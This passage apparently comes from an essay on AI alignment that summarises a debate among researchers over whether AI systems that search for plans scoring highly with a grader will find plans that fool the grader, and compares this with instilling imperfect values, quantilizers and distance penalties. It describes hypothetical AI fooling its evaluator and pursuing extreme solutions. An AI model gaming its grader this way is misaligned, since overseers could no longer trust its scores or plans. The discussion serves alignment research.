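Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects that any capable system's plans result from strong selection, however the system works inside. If it considers only three plans, something must have produced those three, and a process that reliably produces excellent plans has already done much of the selecting. He adds that the mother in Turner's example could instil slightly wrong values. Her child might value challenging work, enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah thinks Turner describes the danger of fooling a grader but doesn't compare it with the danger of instilling the wrong values, and that designers would need good oversight to avoid either.

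Turner answers that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without causing disaster because the agent does not search for cases where they fail, whereas a search for the highest score can be ruined by one badly overrated plan. This is plausible for a difference like that between pink and white diamonds. It is less convincing when a value is missing, as in Yudkowsky's example of boredom, because the agent would competently pursue the wrong thing without deceiving anyone.

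Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also commented, considers people the best example of agents that don't maximize a grader, yet notes that they fall for scams and invent cults, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He argues that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to think at least as many thoughts as that society does, and would have as many chances to be misled. He adds that an AI that gives up maximizing might lose out to a rival that doesn't. Turner thinks exhaustive search wastes effort, since a maximizer has to defend its own evaluations against its own search. A third commenter accepts that planning is risky but expects people to build systems that search for high-scoring plans anyway, because it works, and concludes that someone must learn to make it safe.

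The commenters also discuss a compromise in which a system draws plans from a model of plausible ones and merely favours those that score well. One observes that this amounts to reinventing the quantilizer. Another proposes looking for plans that many graders agree on. Turner objects that part of the system would still be trying to fool each grader while the graders tried not to be fooled. Like the worst-case rule, the proposal fails when the graders share a mistake.

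Yudkowsky had already pointed out that one component that maximizes something is enough to bring extreme solutions back into a system that merely avoids optimizing too hard. The system might accept any adequate plan, but if the component that generates plans minimizes disk use, it may propose flooding the workshop because that plan is shorter to write down.

No experiment has settled the disagreement. Turner makes a strong case against an unrestricted search aimed at a fixed grader, but he doesn't show that instilling good values is easier than building a good grader. His opponents show that every design needs some robustness, but designs may still differ in how much they need.

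### Which remedies matter if distance is the hazard

If distance alone were dangerous, most of these methods would be unnecessary. Prohibitions, reward repair and continued learning of preferences all change which solution scores highest, but a limit on distance would then be enough under any objective. The worst-case rule would give the wrong answer, because it allows the laser, which, like the acid, is absent from the records. Turner's agent would be safe only if the few plans it considered were ordinary, however good its values.

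The penalty on change would still be necessary, because it directly limits one kind of distance. Its designers would stop treating it as a substitute for missing features and drop any plan to relax it as the objective improved.
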